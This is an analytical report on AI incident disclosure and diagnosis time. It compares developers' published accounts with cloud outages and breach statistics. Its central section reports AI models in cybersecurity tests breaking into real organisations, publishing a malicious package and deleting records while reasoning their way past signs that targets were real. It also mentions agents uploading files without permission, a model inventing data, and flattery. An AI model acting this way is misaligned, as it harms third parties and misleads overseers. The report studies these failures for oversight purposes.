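Developers chose whether to publish each of these accounts and how much detail to give. Anthropic said it does not "typically share this level of technical detail", as Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, but it made an exception in September 2025 because of the scope and complexity of the bugs. OpenAI had less choice over the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had already announced a breach and had seen OpenAI's server in its own evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that even the August technical report left matters undisclosed.

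Some incidents stay private for months. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and then invented earnings data it could not find. In two others, agents uploaded files to public websites without permission. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common disclosure standard and that the company was acting voluntarily.

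Unsolved incidents are the most likely to go unpublished, because a postmortem needs a cause to explain. Suppose a developer has ten serious incidents, explains six within 15 days and never explains the other four. If it publishes only the six, an outsider will calculate that it explains 100% of its incidents within 15 days, when the true figure is 60%. Anthropic's failure to reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 is public only because the same fault had a clear explanation on another model.

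An opposing bias favors long incidents. If engineers notice a bad prompt and restore the old one within an hour, the company may publish nothing, or only a line on a status page. Long, complicated failures attract complaints and press coverage, which give the developer more reason to explain what happened. With biases in both directions, it is unclear whether the published cases took more or less time to diagnose than a typical incident, so they are better evidence of what can delay a diagnosis than of how long the average one takes.

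OpenAI's new disclosure procedure would remove some of this bias. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and those who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders. The company plans to publish within six business days if a case is ready, and within 12 business days (at least 16 calendar days) if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, will take longer. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

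The authorities will receive compulsory incident reports even if the developer never finds the cause. But the annual summaries from California and New York may not show how many incidents remain unexplained, because those states don't require reports to include a cause. If the AI Office published how often final European reports contained an incomplete root cause analysis, outsiders could estimate for the first time how many investigations end without finding a cause.

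## A first account that was later revised

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and mainly blamed the test setup. Within six weeks, it found a fourth incident and concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. Anthropic published both accounts in detail, so outsiders can compare them statement by statement.

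### From the first search to the first account

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic reviewed its own test transcripts for anything similar. The July dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the later dates come from its follow-up posts.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
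|---|---|
| 23 July | Began the review, found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations |
| 24 July | Identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Sent notices to the three organisations and to Irregular, the company that had built the tests |
| 30 July | Published its first account |
| August | Found transcripts that the first search had missed |
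| 31 August | Named two problems with the models' behaviour |
| 9 September | Published its full assessment, including a fourth incident |
| 10 September | Corrected two details of that assessment |

Anthropic could stop the tests on the first day without knowing the cause. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the post of 31 August, gives a likely reason for the delay. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

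All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional organisation's network. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. Anthropic described three outcomes:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.
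- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model gained access to a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. (A harness is much the same as a scaffold.) According to this account, the models believed they were in a simulation, arguably with good reason, because the prompt had misinformed them. Anthropic was encouraged that only the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real target, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

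The July post already contained evidence against its own explanation. Opus 4.7 had recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason in any of them. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and had then talked itself out of that conclusion. Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 went, but still treated what the model wrote about its surroundings as what it believed.

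### The incident that the first search missed

The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an AI agent to search them. The search missed another set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, the independent evaluator, and found that they contained a fourth incident.

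In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. The mistake in July seems to have been in choosing which transcripts to search. If so, reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have found this incident, and a low failure rate among them would have offered no reassurance about the runs left out.

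Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,400 times as many as before, including some from training and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person reading one a minute about 77 working years. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

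Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the scan. A scan that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The result also does not rule out milder cases, like those the company had found in August, in which models used other misconfigured test environments without compromising any outside system.

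The count of four also leaves out an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A developer that reports a count of incidents should therefore state whose tests the count covers.

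### A second explanation beside the first

The explanation changed in two steps. On 31 August, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company also listed open questions, including how far the models had realised they were on the real internet and whether they had knowingly ignored signs of this.

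The uncertainty also affected Anthropic's view of its newer models. The next day, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing the recent incident disclosures.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) withdrew the company's earlier claim about the models' beliefs. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude had said, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. It kept its operational explanation, still believing that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed.

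The developer at the clinic could easily make the same mistake. If the agent had written "these look like test records" before deleting real patient records, a first report might state that the agent mistook them for test data, even though the transcript would show only that it wrote the sentence.

### Testing whether the stated belief explained the behaviour

Anthropic first checked whether the signs that the internet was real had been hard to recognise. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the long session leading up to it seems to have changed how the model interpreted that evidence.

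In the next experiment, Anthropic repeatedly restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. If a false belief had caused the behaviour, weakening the belief should have reduced it. This result is probably the best single piece of evidence against the July explanation.

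The evidence does not show that the model knew it was doing harm. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that a system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original approach, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model that was indifferent to whether the system was real would presumably have continued. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

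Momentum may have been part of the cause. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the scope of the task, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its input, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

In unedited restarts, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company to be a long-established business left this almost unchanged, at 67%. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The July account was right that a mistaken assumption played a part, but this model's mistake was to assume it had permission to attack a real company.

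The research model's decision to stop now looks less encouraging because, as an earlier section described, it stopped in only 5.5% of restarts from that point. When Anthropic edited the restarts to give the model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every one within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up during the real incident, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's own harness stopped the command from working, and it tried seven more times. So at least one contributing fault was in the harness and had nothing to do with the models' training or Irregular.

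Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. One translates that activity into text. Anthropic applied it at 234 points where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, and at 44 of them (19%) the output suggested that the environment was real. A second tool found activity associated with words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model described the environment as simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparison passages (8.2%). Anthropic treats these results as weak support because the first tool can produce made-up explanations and the second gives only single-word scores.

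The company still trusts written reasoning and models' answers to follow-up questions the most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Both depend on what the model reports about itself, the kind of evidence that misled the company in July. By September, the company could check both against experiments, but its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

### How much depended on the model

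All four incidents happened in tests from one partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes from this that the incidents were "a problem in the evaluation supply chain" rather than four independent model failures. Having the same partner explains why all four models had internet access, but not how they used it.

Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 and other models from the same points in the transcripts. From the points where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of restarts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. The environment was the same, so the difference came from the models' weights. Two faults seem to have combined, as with the clinic's shortened prompt and new model version. Sealing the environment would have prevented every incident, and using a different model might have prevented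 some.

These restarts covered only one turn and began with a history that another model had written. The results also varied between transcripts, and Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model began to approach unrelated systems. Anthropic therefore also ran each model from the start in the simulated tasks described earlier. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, and the two newest models did so in about a third of theirs.

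A second set of simulations used ordinary coding and data tasks that a model could not complete without testing the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's caption describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this, but the chart shows 70% for an older model, Sonnet 4.6. The simulations suggest that the behaviour isn't confined to cybersecurity exercises, but Anthropic doesn't know how often real users create the conditions that lead to it.

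### No single cause in training

Anthropic also tried to find out why Mythos 5 reasoned in this way. Across five models, it found mild forms of motivated reasoning, which it called "biased reasoning" in September, in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes (single attempts at a training task). Typically, the model reasoned that an action was technically within the rules. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding this kind of reasoning.

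A decision Anthropic made before release is a better lead. It had designed some training tasks to teach models to accept that a task is impossible. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

After the incidents, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from partway through training, and continued training from there with more of these tasks. It scored the resulting model for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The new version averaged about 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake and thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

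OpenAI did not mention a retraining test like this in either of its two explanations of GPT-4o's flattery. The test gives Anthropic's claim about training firmer support, but the result appeared 47 days after the company identified the first incidents. It also doesn't explain why Opus 4.6, which scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, took severely harmful actions in only 21% of the simulated capture-the-flag runs. Anthropic reported that it could not identify a single root cause.

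### Which of the July statements held

The table compares the July account with the September one, including the corrections of 10 September.

| Subject | 30 July | September | Did the first statement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs | No |
| Earliest incident | April | January | No |
| Models involved | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, a research model | The same, plus an early Opus 4.6 | Yes, but incomplete |
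| Source of internet access | Misconfigured test environment | The same | Yes |
| Organisations broken into | Three | The same three, plus a third party in the January incident | Yes, but incomplete |
| Harm done by Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Also changed and deleted records | Yes, but incomplete |
| Systems that installed Mythos 5's package | 15 | 15, probably all run by security companies | Yes |
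| Time the package was available | About an hour | Less than an hour | Roughly |
| Why the models continued | They believed the targets were part of the exercise | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Not as a full explanation |
| The research model's stop | Consistent with newer models behaving better | Possibly a lucky outcome | Much weaker |

Most of the statements that held up were about individual events that left a record, such as which model was running or how many systems installed the package. The statements that proved outright wrong were about the whole set of incidents or the reasons behind them. "Three incidents" and "the earliest dates from April" were true of the transcripts Anthropic had searched. Adding "in the transcripts we have searched so far" would have kept both accurate.

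Anthropic's first description of the harm was less complete than a regulator would want. In July, the company called the Opus 4.7 break-in the most serious of the three, but mentioned only the data that the model had taken or could reach. In September, it added that the model had deleted a user account. The transcript recorded the deletion, so the information was probably available in July, and it is unclear whether staff overlooked it or left it out. The company that lost the account would need to know about the deletion to restore it.

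The count of "fifteen real systems" was right from the start, but it gave little indication of how much harm had occurred and could suggest 15 unsuspecting victims. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them.

A later account can also introduce errors. The September post originally stated that the malicious package had been available for about 90 minutes and that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The next day, Anthropic corrected these figures to less than an hour and one system. Both corrections moved the post back towards the July account, which had given about an hour and one company. A developer that amends a report should also check the unchanged facts against the first version.

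In July, Anthropic could have made a safer statement about the models' reasons: "The models wrote that they were in a simulation. We have not tested whether this explains their actions." This would have taken no longer to prepare. On 8 August, fifteen days after Anthropic identified the incidents, its public explanation was still the one it gave in July. The only correction it had noted by then concerned the name of the test in OpenAI's incident.

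### METR's investigation

In July, Anthropic was in talks with METR about an independent review, and by 9 September the two had signed an agreement. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation will also cover the January incident, which Anthropic has not studied as closely as the other three. The initial term is eight weeks, with an option to extend.

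If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. On 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on these incidents, but the list is incomplete. It also omits METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns the OpenAI case. A long investigation would not be surprising. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and has suggested that narrower early ones could establish basic facts sooner.

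METR has published other work on Anthropic this autumn, but it doesn't establish what happened in these tests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's August risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the speed of the company's research, but it shows how an outside investigation can be limited in what it publishes. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If similar terms apply to the incident investigation, the public may learn whether METR agrees with the September account without seeing enough evidence to understand why.

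## What software outages and security breaches show about diagnosis speed

Eight published AI incidents are too few to show how long diagnosis usually takes, but software outages and security breaches have a much longer record. People usually quote how long a service was down or how long an intruder went unnoticed. Neither figure measures the time needed to find a cause, so comparing them directly with a 72-hour or 15-day deadline would be misleading.

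### Cloudflare and Amazon in late 2025

On 18 November 2025, many websites that rely on Cloudflare to carry and filter their traffic began to show error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them at 11:31. Engineers were not confident of the trigger until 13:37, a little over two hours later.

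The trigger was a file that helps Cloudflare's software recognise bots. It lists the traits, or features, that a machine learning model uses, and a database query rebuilds it every five minutes. At 11:05 Cloudflare had changed the permissions on the database, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The file grew past the software's limit of 200 features, and the software crashed.

Some Cloudflare engineers first suspected an attack, with decent reason. The permissions change was reaching the database gradually, so the query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good one otherwise. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside systems, happened to go down at the same time, and a network called Aisuru had recently carried out a series of large attacks. A report written in the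 first hour might well have described a cyberattack. The team also spent an hour and a half on a storage service that was failing only because it depended on the crashed software.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), engineers took 50 minutes to trace it to DNS, the directory that matches names to network addresses. The entry for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, was empty.

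That was enough to start repairing the entry, but it did not explain why the entry was empty. Two copies of a program had been updating the directory at once. One was unusually slow and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no addresses. Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two processes. According to Converge Digest, AWS at first publicly explained only the DNS failure and promised a detailed analysis in the coming days. Readers were discussing that analysis by 23 October, the date on Hacker News' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in US-East-1 Region* (2025). AWS located the DNS failure in under an hour but took up to four days to publish the cause.

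The repair took far longer than finding the faulty part. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its connection to many of them. Its attempts to reconnect then overloaded it so badly that it made no progress, and engineers had no established procedure for this. The event ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 13 hours after the engineers identified the DNS problem.

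### Ordinary outages at AI companies

AI companies have outages of this kind too. On 14 December 2025, requests to several Claude models failed for 78 minutes. Anthropic's status report, *Elevated errors across many models* (2025), attributes the outage to a routing misconfiguration that made the network drop traffic. Anthropic posted this explanation about an hour after service returned. It did not post that it had "identified" the issue until three minutes after the recovery, although engineers presumably knew earlier. Status page times show when a notice was posted, which can be well after the diagnosis.

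One of the Claude bugs of August 2025 was also a routing error, and Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for it. The misrouted requests in August got answers from the wrong type of server that often looked normal, while those in December got no answer. Since the same company was dealing with a broadly similar fault, much of the difference in speed probably came from how visible the failure was.

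OpenAI's outage on 25 July 2026 had two parts. A configuration update that was incompatible with an internal service caused errors in ChatGPT, the API and Codex from about 1:59 a.m. Pacific time (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers reversed the update, and service returned at about 2:50. But a separate bug in the deployment system prevented them from blocking the update properly, and an automated process reinstalled it at about 4:24. At 3 a.m., OpenAI could have correctly identified the cause but wrongly reported that the incident was over.

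The times below run from the start of each disruption.

| Outage | Faulty part identified | Service restored | Cause published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | 2 h 9 min | 3 h 2 min for most traffic | Same day |
| AWS, 19–20 October 2025 | 50 min | 2 h 52 min for DynamoDB, 14 h 32 min overall | DNS failure at first, full account by 23 October |
| Claude, 14 December 2025 | No later than 1 h 21 min | 1 h 18 min | 2 h 20 min |
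| OpenAI, 25 July 2026 | Not stated | 51 min, then finally 2 h 59 min | Date not stated |

In three of the four outages, the company had recently changed a configuration or a permission, and it restored service by going back to an earlier version of a file or setting. AWS had no such change to undo, because the race condition was already in its software and caused a failure only under particular timing. These are also large, conspicuous failures. AWS promises public summaries only for events with broad and significant impact, and only after closing the issue, so an unsolved problem would not appear in those summaries.

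### Why average durations mislead

The software company Verica runs a larger collection of incidents, the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which Courtney Nash founded. Nash's *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* says it contains over 10,000 public reports from about 600 organisations, ranging from detailed postmortems to status pages, news articles and tweets.

Nash argues against summarising these incidents by their mean duration, often called mean time to resolve, because the data are skewed. If nine outages last an hour each and a tenth lasts 91 hours, the mean is ten hours, even though nine of the ten lasted only one. Slides by Nash (2022) show similar distributions outside the VOID, at three companies from a Google study, with between 350 and 2,186 incidents each.

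She also tested whether the mean would show an improvement. Using companies' real durations, she shortened every incident in one group by 10%, left a control group alone, and compared the two means in many simulated samples. The results varied so widely that in many samples the shortened incidents appeared to have become longer. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a reliable answer, and even its comparisons were sometimes wrong.

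If an AI developer has only a few serious incidents a year, an authority could learn almost nothing from its mean diagnosis time. The share of incidents explained within 72 hours or 15 days would be a better measure. It would still be rough with so few cases, but one very long investigation could not distort it, and it could include incidents that nobody ever explained.

The start and end of an incident also depend partly on judgement. Cloudflare's account puts the start at 11:20 in the text and 11:28 in the timeline. AWS gives 2:20 p.m. as the end of its event, but its staff were still restoring some customers' data clusters at 4:05 the next morning.

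Verica found no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity, so a developer shouldn't treat a quick repair as a sign that little harm occurred. It also found that the share of reports in its database built around a root cause had fallen, and that some large companies were moving to broader analyses. OpenAI's July outage shows why a broader analysis can be useful, because the incompatible update explains the first disruption, but the second also required the bug in the deployment system.

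None of this gives a typical time to diagnosis, because the VOID records how long incidents lasted. An incident can last many times longer than the search for the faulty part, as the AWS case shows. It can also end before engineers find the cause, if they start by undoing a recent change.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security firms measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a computer network before being detected. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, publishes the best-known figure. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median at 14 days for its 2025 investigations, up from 11 in 2024. Detection is still much faster than in 2015, when the median was 146 days according to Fixed Intel.

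How quickly an intrusion is detected depends heavily on who notices it. Organisations found the evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, heard from an outside party in 34%, and heard from the attacker in the other 14%. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives a median time to detection of nine days for intrusions found internally and 25 days for those reported from outside. According to ZeroHunt, the median for externally reported intrusions was 11 days a year earlier, so most of the recent deterioration seems to be in cases that the victims' own monitoring missed.

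Detection time also depends on the attacker's aims. Criminals who want a ransom eventually have to announce themselves, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first learned of the breach from the attacker. Spies benefit from staying hidden. The median time to detection was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted an average of 393 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) points out that when an intrusion lasts longer than the logs are kept, the victim can't tell how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion reached. Mandiant warns that a company in this position may have to assume the worst case and disclose that. An AI developer that knows how many sessions ran on a faulty version,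 but no longer has their text, would be in much the same position.

### From 14 days to 247

IBM's figure is far higher, at an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. It comes from the 2026 edition of the company's annual study with the Ponemon Institute, which IBM (2026) announced on 29 July. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) breaks this into 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, the total rose 2.5% after five years of improvement, and was 256 days for breaches of data held in several locations.

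| | Mandiant | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 14 days | 247 days |
| What it covers | Intrusion to detection | Identification and containment |
| Type of average | Median | Mean |
| Sample | Targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | 602 organisations with incidents between March 2025 and February 2026 |
| Source of the data | Mandiant's own investigations | Interviews and survey answers |

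The fairer comparison is between Mandiant's 14 days and IBM's 183, since both end when someone finds the breach. The type of average alone could account for that gap. If seven intrusions lasted 14 days each and three lasted 577, the median would be 14 days and the mean 183. Differences between the samples probably contribute too. Mandiant's investigators examine the victim's systems themselves, while IBM's study, which Alston & Bird describes as a survey, relies on what organisations report. The published averages aren't enough to work out how much of the gap comes from each.

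Neither sample can include intrusions that nobody has found yet. If those tend to be the stealthiest, both figures understate how long intruders go unnoticed.

IBM's 64-day figure is the only one of these that covers work after discovery, but it doesn't measure diagnosis time. A company can lock an intruder out without learning how they got in, or it can find the weak point on the first day and then spend two months removing the intruder from every system they reached.

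### What a late discovery costs

A 15-day reporting period starts only after discovery, so a median dwell time of 14 days does not use up any of it. But late discovery leaves the developer with less evidence. Anthropic retains the text of requests to its most capable models for 30 days. If AI incidents were discovered as quickly as the intrusions in Mandiant's data, a developer that noticed one itself after nine days would have 21 days before scheduled deletion, and one that heard from an outsider after 25 days would have five. After 122 days, the text would normally have been deleted long ago.

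The few AI cases with known dates suggest discovery can take much longer than 14 days. Anthropic took about three months to find the April break-in by its models and about seven months to find the January one. These delays are closer to the median for espionage than to 14 days, but the models weren't hiding from Anthropic's monitoring.

### Confirming a cause by undoing it

Once a developer knows about an incident, outages are a better guide than breaches to how fast it might find the cause, provided it can test explanations as easily as engineers can in an outage. In OpenAI's July outage, errors stopped when engineers removed the update, returned when the automated process reinstalled it, and stopped again when engineers removed it a second time. This was an unusually good test of the cause, though nobody planned it, because coincidence is a much less likely explanation for the whole sequence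 than for a single recovery.

Such tests are quick because an outage makes so many requests fail. If half of all requests fail independently, ten successes in a row would happen by luck about once in 1,000 tries, so an engineer can judge a repair in seconds. In the clinic's replays, where the agent wrongly deleted records 9% of the time, ten clean runs would happen by luck 39% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, a developer would need 32 clean runs, or 299 if the failure rate were 1%.

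Cloudflare's outage shows how this reasoning can fail even when errors are common. Its network recovered whenever the database produced a good file. An engineer who had reversed an unrelated change just then would have seen millions of successful requests and could easily have concluded that reversing it had fixed the problem. Every server was using the same file, so the requests were not independent.

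A developer also learns less from undoing a release if it contained several changes, as the GPT-4o update did. When reversing a single setting stops the harm, the company learns that this setting was the trigger.

### Failures without an alarm

The same Cloudflare fault also caused a failure that produced no error. Some customers were still on an older version of its software, which did not crash when it received the bad file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people. Cloudflare found this while investigating the crashes, and it would probably have taken longer to notice if every customer had been on the older version.

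Most behavioural failures in AI models are more like the older version. The model returns an answer and the server logs a success, but the content of the answer is faulty.

Intruders can be hard to notice too, but they often leave traces that are suspicious in themselves, such as malware or an administrator account that nobody recognises. The clinic's agent had permission to use the database, and deleting duplicates was its job, so a search of the log for suspicious activity might miss its delete commands. A reviewer would recognise the mistake only if they knew that two of the patients were a father and his son.

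### Which AI incidents resemble which

Sudden, obvious failures after a release resemble ordinary outages. ChatGPT's garbled output in February 2024 is the clearest example, and OpenAI explained it in about a day. In such cases, a developer can reasonably expect to identify the faulty component within hours, though judging by the AWS case, understanding the full mechanism may take several days. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt was similar, because xAI could find a single recent change and test whether it was the cause by removing it.

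The theft of model weights is an ordinary kind of security breach, so Mandiant's figures apply to it fairly directly. They apply only partly to agents that break into other organisations' systems. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect it to its own agents. A developer whose agents broke in may have a transcript of everything they read and wrote, which is a large advantage over most breach investigators. But the developer also has to find out why its model attacked anyone, which can take months, while a breach investigator can often stop after establishing how the intruder got in and what they took.

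Neither comparison fits a model that misbehaves occasionally or gets slightly worse. Anthropic took about seven weeks to explain Claude Code's decline, although it could reverse all three changes responsible. GPT-4o's flattery falls between such cases and the outages, because OpenAI could quickly withdraw the update but could not quickly confirm what in training had caused the flattery.

The clinic's case resembles both a security breach and a software outage. The developer learned of the deletion from an outsider, as in a third of Mandiant's cases, and the deployer can restore the old system prompt as easily as Cloudflare restored an old file. But restoring the prompt would not show what part the new weights played in the deletion.

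## Which report fields are realistic at 72 hours and at 15 days

In the clinic's case, the developer's report to New York is due three days after it opens the transcript, and its report to the European authorities is due eight days after that. The published incidents and the arithmetic of reruns roughly indicate which fields it could fill in accurately by each date.

The table uses three ratings. A firm entry rests on records, and the developer does not expect to change it. A provisional entry is a best estimate that later evidence may well change. "Not yet knowable" means any answer would be a guess. The ratings assume that the developer has its own logs and some help from the deployer, and that it counts the 72 hours and 15 days from the day it learned its model was involved. They apply to the event the developer is reporting. Other affected users and earlier warnings have their own rows.

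| Field | At 72 hours | At 15 days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Firm for a single action, provisional for a lasting fault | The same: one published end date moved on day 19 | Cases |
| Model and version | Firm: they are in the request log | Firm | Cases |
| Plain description | Firm: it needs no cause | Firm | Cases |
| Why the event qualifies | Provisional: some legal tests depend on the cause | Provisional: testing a cause can take weeks | Judgement |
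| Harm and victims | Provisional: covers known victims only | Provisional: more may come forward | Cases |
| Chain of events | Provisional: other organisations hold part of it | Provisional: a link may still be missing | Cases |
| Evidence held | Provisional: the deployer may have more | Firm: others have had time to answer | Judgement |
| Action taken | Firm: the developer's own staff took it | Firm | Cases |
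| Number affected | Provisional: a wide range | Provisional: a narrower range | Cases |
| Root cause | Not yet knowable, unless one recent change explains it | Provisional: often incomplete | Cases |
| Related near misses | Not yet knowable: the search has barely begun | Provisional: a search can miss some | Cases |
| Proof that the fix works | Not yet knowable, unless failures are frequent | Provisional: long sessions limit the number of runs | Judgement, from run counts |

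The root cause ratings come from the eight published AI incidents. In two of them, the developer gave an explanation within 72 hours that it did not later change, and in four it did so within 15 days. Eight cases that companies chose to publish are limited evidence, but they are enough to show that if a law required developers to report a cause within three days, they would often report the wrong one.

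The developer can fill in "Action taken" reliably only by describing what its staff did. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff reported shutting down every version of the research model, then found another one running six days later. A developer can safely write "We reversed the update at 14:00", but it may not yet know whether the harm has stopped.

The developer will usually have taken some action to report by then. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it can quickly withdraw a model worldwide, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it could do so within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. Both statements are the companies' own survey answers.

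The rating for why an event qualifies is a judgement because there are no public examples to check it against. California keeps its reports confidential, and New York's law is not yet in force. None of the rules requires proof that a fix works, but a European developer has to take steps to reduce the risk before it can call an incident resolved, and it would want some evidence that those steps had worked.

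### Three invented incidents

The ratings change a good deal with the type of fault and the quality of the records, as three cases show.

In the first case, a developer installs new token-selection code on one of its two types of server. For three days, 2% of the answers from those servers contain a wrong digit. A cold-storage company uses the model to set its freezer temperatures, and one wrong digit ruins a warehouse full of food. The developer has full logs.

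The clinic provides the second case, in the version where the developer has a full transcript.

The third concerns a pharmacy chain's chatbot. A man tells a newspaper that the chatbot assured his mother that two medicines were safe to take together, and that she is now in hospital. The pharmacy has a zero-retention contract with the developer and keeps no transcripts of its own.

A single rating in this table applies at both deadlines. Where the rating changes, the one for 72 hours comes first.

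| Field | Freezer, full logs | Clinic, full transcript | Pharmacy, no logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Firm | Firm | Provisional |
| Model and version | Firm | Firm | Provisional, then firm |
| Plain description | Firm | Firm | Provisional |
| Why the event qualifies | Firm | Provisional | Provisional |
| Harm and victims | Provisional | Provisional | Provisional |
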